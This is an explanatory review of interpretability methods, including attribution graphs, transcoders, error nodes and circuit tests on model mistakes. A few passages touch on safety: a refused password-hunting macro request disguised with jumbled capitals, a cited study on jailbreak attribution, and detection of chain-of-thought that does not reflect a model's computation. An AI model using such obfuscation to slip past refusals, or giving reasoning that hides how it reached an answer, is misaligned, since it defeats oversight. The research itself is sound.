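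Perhaps the best result comes from asking the model to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. It says "Yes", and if the colour is changed to red it says "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the prompt. In both prompts, the decisive features received strong input from rather similar features on "banana", so a graph with only features and edges could not show why the answers differed. The difference came from which attention heads attended to "banana". One set, which the researchers call concordance heads, does so when the colour fits, and another set, the discordance heads, does so when it doesn't.

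Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either type could also flip the answer. The same heads seem to check "18+5=23", and the model apparently doesn't compute the sum there either. It uses a feature for numbers five apart, which matches the 5 in the question. At least the banana account counts as a usable explanation.

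It is hard to say how much this adds to the quarter of prompts that gave satisfying insight, because Kamath and colleagues describe a handful of prompts on one model and don't report how many they tried. They already had a hypothesis about several of these prompts. That is a fair way to test a fix, but it gives little evidence of how often the fix would work elsewhere.

### What the scores leave out

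How much attention a token gets depends on its own score and on the scores of the tokens it competes with. In the invented example, suppose someone adds the "correct answer" feature to "1865" with activation 3. The score of "1945" is still 4 and its split into pairs is the same, but its share of attention falls from 98% to about 50%. Explaining an attention pattern therefore requires explaining why the head did not attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues can compute the scores for every position, but they have to look through them manually to find such effects. The problem remained when Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) described *HeadVis*, a tool for exploring heads. They noted that studying one pair of tokens at a time hides any logic based on competition.

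The number of terms is another difficulty. If 200 features are active at each of two positions, one head's score splits into 40,000 feature pairs, and the same happens for every other head and pair of positions. A list of feature pairs also leaves out token order in many models, because they add information about position inside the attention calculation. Order matters if, for example, a text mentions two aunts and the model should presumably copy the more recent name. Kamath and colleagues left the question of token order open.

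Explaining what a head does on one prompt also doesn't tell us what it does in general. Luger and colleagues went back to a head from the multiple-choice circuit and looked at the texts on which it was most active. None of the top examples were multiple-choice questions. The head also seems to help classify sentiment and track speakers in a dialogue, each time by copying content that other features have marked as relevant. Their best guess is that these are all examples of one general behaviour, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test.

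The researchers were similarly surprised by a head that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Based on the feature pairs in individual examples, the head seemed to work for any year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried the years one by one, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

Even the attended token can be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". A map of which words the model attended to would not have explained why, but the feature pairs did. An earlier head had copied Zambian features onto the "a", and the later head tends to connect places that don't belong together. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

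### Turning attention itself into features

An alternative is to train a readable substitute for the attention calculation, just as transcoders are trained to replace MLPs. *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary*, a project from a research training programme in the winter of 2023–24, did this for three of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. It trained one transcoder for the queries and another for the keys, with 2,400 features each. The two were trained to reproduce the attention pattern after the softmax, so training rewarded them less for representing differences in score that the softmax makes irrelevant.

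With 12 heads per layer, there were about 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head. The project then trained a mask to remove combinations that made no difference to the attention pattern. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer. Substituting the reconstructed patterns into the model reduced its performance only slightly. Some of the remaining combinations explained why known heads attend to names, but many others were opaque. Between 80% and 95% of the features never became active, which might mean that attention uses few features or that the training was poor.

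*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) also found sparse interactions between query and key features, with one pair far stronger than the rest, which is further evidence that few pairs matter. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does not use dictionaries. It compares how queries and keys vary together under conditions that differ in one respect, which isolates the part of the head's calculation that handles that respect. The method recovered the right structure in heads trained on an artificial task, where the researchers already knew the structure.

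*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole attention layer with a larger set of simpler heads, called Lorsa, of which few are active at once. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa with transcoders and list the feature pairs behind each attention step. In a chess-playing model, the substitutes still have errors of up to 30% of the size of the original output, and the attention substitutes are weaker in the middle layers (*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, 2026). Luger and colleagues note that each Lorsa head writes in only one direction, so a single behaviour such as copying is split across many heads. The rule for where each head attends is also still complicated.

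*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changed the model, training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. The new model's graphs are therefore much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not compute its answers the way the original did.

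Freezing attention is still common practice. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) and *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) both treat attention as constant. The second uses attribution graphs to study models that answer from retrieved documents. These graphs can show how much a passage contributed to a wrong answer, but not why the model used that passage when a better one was available.

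## What goes wrong with long, unfamiliar or many-step prompts?

Frozen attention explains only some of the failures. In their paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues also had trouble with obscure names and disguised language, long chains of internal steps, prompts of more than about 100 tokens, and behaviour that can't be reduced to a single output token. More computing power and better software should ease some of these problems, but others are inherent to attribution graphs.

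### Rare names and disguised requests

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. A user asks the model to write an Office macro that searches for passwords, but types the request with jumbled letters and capitals, as in "TAhT SEaRChEs", and the model refuses. The graph shows refusal-related features where the reply begins, but almost all the nodes on the jumbled words are error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't show what in the request led the model to refuse.

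In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, an August 2025 review by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes often prevent them from tracing the important circuits.

One cause is that the transcoder's dictionary, meaning its full set of features, has none for the concept involved. Training reduces the average error over a large sample of text, so a feature is worth learning only if it helps often enough. Roughly,

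$$\text{gain}_i \approx p_i\,\Delta_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which concept $i$ occurs and $\Delta_i$ is how much a feature for it would reduce the error there. If two concepts are equally distinctive but one occurs on one token in 1,000 and the other on one in 10 million, a feature for the first is worth 10,000 times as much. Training therefore spends a limited number of features on common concepts.

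Training also provides few examples of rare concepts. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku trained on about 16 billion tokens, so a village name that occurs once per billion tokens would have appeared about 16 times. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites tests on synthetic data in which dictionaries recovered rare features less well than frequent ones.

The jumbled request is probably a different case. Password theft is not an obscure topic, and the model recognised enough of the request to refuse it. But the transcoder learned to imitate the MLPs on ordinary text, and broken words with random capitals produce unusual activity. Ameisen and colleagues offer this explanation and add that even a transcoder with no error on its training text could have large errors on unfamiliar text.

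### How far a larger dictionary helps

A larger dictionary can include features for rarer concepts. When Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of features, the reconstruction error fell and more of the paths in their graphs went through features, though with diminishing returns. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for their 18-layer model with 10 million features, roughly half the error for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million.

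The relation between size and error is better documented for sparse autoencoders. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measured it on GPT-2 small and on a series of models up to GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) writes the fitted law as

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k),$$

where $n$ is the number of features in the dictionary and $k$ is the number active on a token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more features may be active at once. The second term doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error of 22% consists of 12 points that can shrink and 10 that can't, and that $\alpha$ is 0.2. Ten times as many features would then reduce the error to 17.6%, and 100 times as many would reduce it to 14.8%.

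It is unclear whether the second term is a fundamental limit. *The Geometric Wall* describes it as variance that no dictionary can capture at a given $k$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* is more cautious, because the constant is extrapolated beyond the sizes measured so far and other methods might not have the same floor.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) supports the cautious reading. It divided the error in one layer of Google's Gemma 9B into several parts, including features the dictionary lacked and a "nonlinear" part that was harder for new autoencoders to learn. The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer undiscovered features, so enlarging the dictionary would probably reduce it less. But autoencoders trained on earlier components of the model did reduce it, which suggests that at least some of the floor comes from the method.

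Another option is to trace circuits through the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary, as Arora and colleagues do. This method has no reconstruction error, so its graphs have no error nodes. A neuron graph of the jumbled request would not have the same gap, but someone would still have to work out what the neurons on those tokens represent.

### Losses over many steps

Losses to error nodes compound with every step, as the replacement scores showed. If a method traces 80% of the influence at each step, about 33% is still traced after five steps and 11% after ten.

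| Traced at each step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

The calculation assumes that every step loses the same share of influence. A real chain may do better if the lost influence mostly concerns side issues, such as the prompt's language. It may also do much worse, because one missing feature in the middle can cut off everything before it.

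Cross-layer transcoders help by shortening the chain of features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read and has fewer steps where the explanation can fail, but it may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction, which may well happen in the original model.

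Errors also build up when researchers test a graph by intervention. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The match got significantly worse over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries made the errors in size worse. Some mismatch is expected, because the error nodes keep their values from the unmodified prompt even when an earlier step changes. The researchers suspect that the frozen divisors also contribute. A graph's predictions are therefore more trustworthy for the next step than for a step many layers later.

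Better transcoders can raise the share of influence traced at each step, so this is largely an engineering limit. But keeping 80% of the influence over ten steps requires tracing almost 98% at each step.

### Too many nodes, and features that are too narrow

A graph can also be too complicated to understand even when it has few error nodes. After pruning, it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In a graph with 500 nodes and 20,000 edges, the average node has 40 inputs, so about 64,000 three-edge paths lead back from it. An expert who spends an hour or two annotating such a graph may still end up with only a simplified account. Better software can make the graph easier to explore, but if hundreds of parts matter to the answer, no short account can be complete.

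Some of the complexity comes from feature splitting, where the dictionary contains many narrow features instead of the one general feature a reader would want. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A related problem is feature absorption, where narrow features cover some of the cases a general feature would otherwise cover. For example, the general feature may represent only American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

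Feature splitting spreads one step of the computation over many nodes. Each node has only a small influence, so pruning may delete several even when the step as a whole is important. The model can also represent the same concept with different features on two prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether the prompts share a mechanism. Merging features into supernodes by hand helps, but it takes work and probably loses information.

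Splitting can even make it unclear what the model is doing. Models appear to find a rhyme for "bent" by using features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the exact rhyme. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues can't yet tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split up a single rule.

More computing power doesn't solve feature splitting, because the "say 'during'" features became narrower as the transcoder grew. A larger dictionary therefore represents rare concepts better but common ones worse. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is a hierarchical dictionary in which general and specific features can coexist. If they are right, splitting is a limit of today's flat dictionaries rather than of interpretability in general.

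Automated labelling has made large graphs cheaper to annotate. The program by Patel and colleagues costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585. They compared it with human annotation on 15 graphs by giving a language model the description of a group and asking which of ten features belonged to it. The model chose correctly 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% of the time for the groups the program made when given only the 50 most influential features.

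This test shows that the labels fit the groups, but not that each group has a single function in the computation. The program groups features by their descriptions, without using their layers, their positions in the prompt or the edges between them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by their activations on a set of related prompts, and ADAG groups them by their measured effects. None of these programs can label the part of the computation that an error node stands for.

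### Prompts beyond about a hundred tokens

Long prompts are difficult mainly because they require so much computation. At about 235 active features per token, a 10-token prompt gives a graph with 2,350 feature nodes, and a 100-token prompt gives one with 23,500. The average GAIA2 input, at 12,374 tokens, would give about 2.9 million. A full graph needs a backward pass for every active feature, and each pass takes longer on a longer prompt, so the total computation grows at least with the square of the prompt's length.

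Ameisen and colleagues can reduce the work by starting at the output and exploring only the most influential nodes. They count the unexplored nodes as errors, so exploring fewer nodes leaves more of the answer unexplained.

In practice, prompt length and graph size have been tightly limited. In August 2025, Neuronpedia's public graph tool accepted at most 64 tokens for the open model Qwen3-4B. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skipped prompts longer than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 feature nodes.

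The features themselves seem to work well on long text. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024-token passages and tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was only 12% higher than on the training data. More memory and faster software should therefore make longer graphs possible. But a longer prompt also gives the model more tokens to attend to, and a standard graph doesn't explain why the model attends to particular ones.

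Tan and colleagues' coarser graphs covered thousands of tokens, but they don't separate the concepts at each token, and they left some mathematics failures unexplained.

### Behaviour that no single token decides

An attribution graph starts from one output token. This works for a one-word answer such as "Austin", but if we want to know why a model took one side in an essay, there may be no single token that captures the choice. A researcher could trace every token of a 300-token answer, but would then have 300 graphs and no standard way to combine them. Faster computers wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from the design of the method, which doesn't determine which graphs matter.

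The problem is common in models that write out their reasoning before answering. A graph for the final token may show little more than the model copying a result from its previous sentence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the same weakness in input attribution for models that handle images and text. For example, a model might read a speed limit from a photograph, write it down and use it several sentences later. A method that follows only a few steps gives most of the credit to the written number and little to the photograph. The paper's method instead adds up contributions along all direct and indirect paths.

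*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate attribution graph for each written step. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on four datasets in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, and on two of them it exceeded the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory. They therefore traced only selected tokens in each sentence.

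To select tokens, the method first discards those the model was nearly certain about. It replaces each remaining candidate with another token, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. It then traces back from the last of the highest-scoring tokens, allowing only features at the selected tokens as sources. This reduced the number of traced tokens by 62–69% and peak memory by 48–55%.

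Because the filter discards some tokens, the graph can't show a cause that lies at one of them. Shen and colleagues also use a neural network to compress each graph into a vector, rather than reading the graphs themselves. A detector compares these vectors with others that represent the written sentences, to judge whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation. Its judgments matched human labels in 69–78% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the reasoning doesn't reflect the computation, the detector doesn't identify the steps the model took instead.

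Other methods cover more text by leaving out the model's internal steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the reasoning into units, removes them one at a time and fits linear equations for how much each unit depends on earlier ones. *Tokengeist* (2026) is for conversations where an AI agent acts over many turns. It scores earlier turns by how much they contributed to a chosen passage, then repeats the process from the highest-scoring turns until it has a map of sources. Such a map might trace an agent's action to an email it read 20 turns earlier, but it would not show how the model got from the email to the action.

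## Can the methods explain what a model fails to do and what it gets wrong?

An attribution graph can show why a model said "Austin". Someone investigating a fault often needs to know why the model did not do something, such as admit that it had no answer. Omissions like this are harder to explain because the graph contains only features that were active on the prompt, and the explanation may involve an inactive one.

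Nearly all of a transcoder's millions of features are inactive on any given token, mostly because they are irrelevant to the text. But other features may be suppressing a few of them, and that suppression may explain the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues can add a suppressed feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but they then lose the method's main advantage, which is that it needs no prior hypothesis.

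### The default "can't answer" response

Lindsey and colleagues found this kind of suppression when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku avoids inventing facts. Without the chat format, the model completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a guess, "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologises and declines to answer. In the graph for the first word of the apology, sports features push towards naming a sport, but "can't answer" features push more strongly towards the apology. The "can't answer" features get input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so the model seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthen the "can't answer" features.

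The model answers "Basketball" to the question about Michael Jordan. A standard graph for that word can show what promoted it, but not why the model didn't apologise. The researchers therefore took the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt and traced their inputs on the Jordan prompt, where these features were inactive or weaker. They found that features for Michael Jordan activated features for known entities and for questions with known answers, which inhibited the "can't answer" features through negative edges.

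Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 3 and gets a default input of 8 in any chat (these numbers are invented). On the Batkin prompt, an "unfamiliar name" feature adds 2, so the pre-activation is 10 and the "can't answer" feature is active. On the Jordan prompt, a "known answer" feature and a "known entity" feature each subtract 6, so the pre-activation is −4 and the "can't answer" feature is off. A standard graph then omits that feature and the two edges that explain why it is off.

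Interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But these effects required strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

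The researchers compared the two prompts to work out which of the millions of inactive features to examine. They could also build on *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), which had used sparse autoencoders to find features that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, and had shown that steering these features could cause refusals or hallucinations.

The same features helped to explain a real mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar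 enough to activate these features, although the model couldn't name a paper he wrote. This is a usable explanation of why the model didn't decline, but it depended on features the researchers had already found with the Batkin and Jordan prompts.

Other behaviour may work similarly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether a model detects a concept injected into its activations. It describes "gate" features that are associated with answering no and become less active after an injection.

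### Looking for suppressed features without a contrast pair

A contrast pair requires a second prompt on which the missing response does occur. Such a prompt is easy to find for a response as common as "I don't know", but much harder to find when a model overlooks a consideration that nobody has thought to look for.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time and noting which inactive features then become active. On a 10-token prompt with 2,350 active features, this would take 2,350 runs. But this method would miss the "can't answer" feature in the example above, because switching off either inhibitor alone raises the pre-activation only to 2. Testing every pair of active features would take about 2.8 million runs.

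Studying the transcoder's weights directly, without reference to any prompt, is also not enough. Many of those weights are interference, connecting features in ways that play no useful part in the model's computation. Keeping only connections between features that are often active together could filter out interference, but it would also discard some of the most important inhibitory connections, because two features are rarely active together if one reliably switches the other off.

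*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) separates suppressed features from idle ones by measuring how strongly the input drives a feature and how strongly active features inhibit it. The paper applies this method to cases where a model fails to refuse, but the evidence on these cases conflicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) found that suppression of safety features did not predict whether an attack succeeded.

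Inhibition is easier to find when the inhibiting feature is active and acts directly on the output. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) still used paired prompts, comparing those on which a model calls a tool with those on which it analyses the request instead. Many features that were more active on the analysis prompts worked against a tool call. Removing the effects of five features, out of 655,360 in four layers, raised the rate of tool calls on the analysis prompts to 25.5%. The model still made no call on the rest, so these five features only partly explain why it doesn't call a tool.

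### Testing circuits on the model's mistakes

Explaining a wrong answer requires explaining both why the model favored it and why the model didn't favor the right one. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether published and automatically extracted circuits make the same mistakes as the models they came from. Each circuit consists of attention heads, or of connections between heads and MLPs, and is meant to cover a whole task.

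The main example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model should continue with "Sara". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out a circuit for this task by hand, and it became a standard test case. In their account, some heads detect that "Courtney" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the other name to the output. The circuit also includes heads that make the right answer less likely.

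Zhang and colleagues compared the circuit's choice between the two names, $\hat{y}_C$, with the model's choice, $\hat{y}_M$. They did this separately for prompts where the model's choice matches the correct answer $y$ and prompts where it does not:

$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y), \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y).$$

If the model wrongly says "Courtney" and the circuit says "Sara", the circuit has solved the task but failed to explain the model.

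The distinction matters because GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors. The table gives the results under mean ablation, which sets everything outside the circuit to its average activation.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
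|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning extract circuits automatically. Zhang and colleagues set all three to match the model's full output distribution rather than to favour the right answer, but the circuits still failed to reproduce most of the model's errors. Faithfulness here is based on how far the right name leads the wrong one on average. The two circuits that score well above 1 therefore favour the right name more strongly than the model does, which fits with their low agreement with the model on errors.

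The exact numbers depend on what replaces the activity outside the circuit. When the researchers used activations from a similar prompt with three different names, instead of averages, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, and its agreement on right answers fell to 91.2%.

### Rare errors, close calls and an exception

One possible reason for the gap is that errors are rare in the data used to find a circuit. In a follow-up with ACDC, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the 100,000 test prompts, the circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors but about 7,600 fewer right answers. Rarity also can't explain the gap on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because Google's Gemma 2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used for discovery.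 A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

Another possible reason circuits reproduce errors less often than right answers is that models tend to favour their wrong answers by small margins, which a slightly inaccurate circuit could reverse. To check this, the researchers paired each error with a right answer that the model had favoured by a similar margin. On the name task, the gap for the EAP-IG circuit shrank from 57 to 40 percentage points, but the manual circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers and only 14.8% of the errors. Small margins explained more of the gap on the science questions. One circuit for Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of all right answers but on only 46.7% of the matched ones, less than its 54.9% agreement on errors. For Gemma 2 on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to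 21 points remained at several circuit sizes.

The clearest exception comes from a four-layer model without MLPs, which predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function. The EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of this model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. There were 14 possible answers, so the circuit is unlikely to have matched so many errors by luck. But it disagreed with the model on about a third of all prompts, and its faithfulness was only 0.65. The manual circuit for the same task showed the usual pattern, reproducing 77.1% of right answers and 35.8% of errors.

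### Adding the missing parts

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads to add to the manual circuit so that it would reproduce the model's errors it had missed. Their program chose 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, from 3,574 candidates. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on errors and fell from 99.34% to 98.93% on right answers. Random additions of the same structure raised agreement on errors to between 17% and 41%. Biasing the manual circuit towards the repeated name, with the same drop in agreement on right answers, raised it to 20%.

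The new circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers, so its overall agreement with the model improved by only about 0.1 percentage points. Almost all of the improvement on errors is therefore invisible in the overall figure.

Many of the recovered errors seem to start with the object in the sentence, such as "bone". The added heads carry information from this word that changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on to the name movers, which then copy the wrong name. When the researchers inserted the altered inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the information from the object with information from "snack" restored the right answer on 107. In 68 of those cases, the correction disappeared if the researchers held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed.

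In a second mechanism, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, which makes the name movers less likely to retrieve it. Restoring this change reproduced 35 of the errors.

This is a fairly detailed account of why a model makes particular mistakes, though it doesn't identify what about "bone" matters. The counts come from interventions in the circuits, not in the full model, so they fall a little short of the standard for a usable explanation.

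### What this means for diagnosing faults

If a circuit gives the right answer where the model gives the wrong one, at least part of the cause must lie outside the circuit. On the name task, the manual circuit gave the right answer for about 85% of the model's errors under mean ablation. An engineer who searched that circuit for the faulty part would usually be looking in the wrong place. The circuit can still serve as a baseline. Zhang and colleagues added components to it until the error came back. Their search needed several hundred known errors and a task with a fixed set of answers, which is more than most investigations of a fault start with.

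Looking for features that are active when a model fails is easier but can mislead. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tried this on the same name task with 300 prompts. They counted any first word other than the correct name as a failure, so GPT-2 small failed much more often, on about 20% of prompts. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active when the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts. This suggested that the model had confused two meanings of "key". But removing the feature did not improve accuracy on those prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%. In five repetitions with different random prompts, the feature had the strongest association with failure only once, although the model still failed often on "the keys".

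Stopping a wrong answer by removing a feature is weak evidence that the feature caused it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* found that in three of four domains, random sets of features stopped the original answer at most 25 percentage points less often than the labelled ones. Making the model produce a chosen alternative was much harder than stopping the original answer. A proposed cause is more convincing if adding it to a prompt that the model gets right produces the same mistake.

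Systematic errors may be easier to explain than scattered ones. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies three small Pythia models at a stage of training when they do worse than chance on a naming task. Interventions on selected attention heads support the explanation that the models have learned to copy a repeated name but suppress it only weakly. This mistake has one dominant cause, but the errors of a nearly perfect model may each depend on small influences that a compact circuit leaves out.

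### How far the results apply to attribution graphs

An attribution graph can't fail Zhang and colleagues' test in the same way, because its local replacement model matches the original model's output by construction, whether that output is right or wrong. Each graph also describes only one prompt, and in their review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph of a mistake can therefore include influences that matter only on that prompt, which a circuit chosen for its average performance over thousands of prompts may drop.

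But even when the match is exact, a person may not be able to read the cause from the graph, because the cause may lie in the error nodes or in what determined the model's attention. The object word on the name task acts partly by changing the name movers' attention, so a standard graph would probably miss that step. Pruning could also remove the cause of an error when the margin is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main steps favour the right answer by 2 logits and many small influences together favour the wrong one by 2.5. The model gets the answer wrong by 0.5, but a graph that keeps only the main steps would show the right answer ahead by 2.

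A closer equivalent of the test would be to run the replacement model without its error nodes and check whether it makes the same mistakes as the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured 50% agreement in a run of this kind, but only on tokens that the original had predicted correctly, so the result doesn't show how well the features capture errors.

Some evidence suggests that feature graphs reveal sources of error that older circuits omit. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe work by the company Goodfire on how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The graph included features that promote larger numbers whatever the starting year, and one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help here. Earlier researchers had described a rather different circuit. Zhang and colleagues left this task out because the earlier work reported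 no errors on it, so their study can't show whether these unsuitable rules ever lead the model to a wrong answer.

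## When is a convincing explanation false?

When error nodes cover most of a graph, as they do for the jumbled request about passwords, anyone can see that the tracing has failed. A graph can also have clear labels and sensible arrows but not describe what the model did. This is worse, because reading the graph won't reveal the mistake. Some of the graphs counted in the figure of a quarter could be like this.

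### Matching an output by a different mechanism

A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output, but it may compute that output differently. Suppose an MLP responds to a signal $u$ in the residual stream, and a second signal $v$ equals $u$ on every text in the transcoder's training data. A transcoder that uses $v$ instead of $u$ will have no reconstruction error on those texts, and its features may be easy to label. But its graphs will trace the answer back to whatever produced $v$, which the MLP does not use. The mistake becomes visible only when one signal changes without the other.

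Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as how closely the replacement model's mechanisms match the original's. They hope to improve it by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match every layer as well as the final output, but they can't guarantee it. Error nodes correct the output on one prompt without correcting the mechanism. The researchers compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point but can drift away from it elsewhere. Testing whether the mechanisms match requires making the same change in both models and comparing the effects.

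### What an intervention can confirm

Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting feature C, and C promoting the answer. Ameisen and colleagues test this with a procedure called constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be with A suppressed, and hold the outputs at those values. The original model then runs normally from the end of the range, except that its attention patterns stay fixed.

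Within the range, A affects B through the same weights that the researchers used to draw the edge:

$$\Delta h_B = \Delta a_A\, w_{A \to B}.$$

If the range ends at the layer where B reads its input, B is certain to change as the graph predicts, so that change is no evidence for the graph. Researchers can test the graph by checking whether C and the answer also change as predicted, because those effects depend on parts of the model that the researchers haven't fixed.

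Such predictions can fail. In the known-entity circuit, features for unfamiliar names strengthen the "can't answer" features, but activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Michael Jordan prompt did not make the model decline. The connection between the two might misrepresent the original model, or the features for known names might have been too strong. In the earlier invented example, an extra input of 2 would raise the "can't answer" feature from −4 to −2, which is still below its threshold of 3. A failed intervention shows that an account is incomplete or wrong but doesn't identify the faulty part.

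Successful interventions can also be misleading if they are very strong. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths ad hoc. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero didn't change the answer enough. In the graph for the acronym "DAG", reversing the group that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the answer, while setting it to minus five times its normal activation had a clear effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so they have to overcompensate for the rest. That is plausible, but a very strong intervention may also put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. The researchers also tried several layer ranges and typically reported the one with the largest effect, which tends to exaggerate how much a group matters.

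Their broader measurements are more informative because they cover all the features in a graph. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature and recorded how much the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. This agreement is fairly good, but the comparison ignored signs, so it would not detect an inhibiting feature that the graph showed as an exciting one. Constrained patching also forces direct effects, which may account for some of the agreement.

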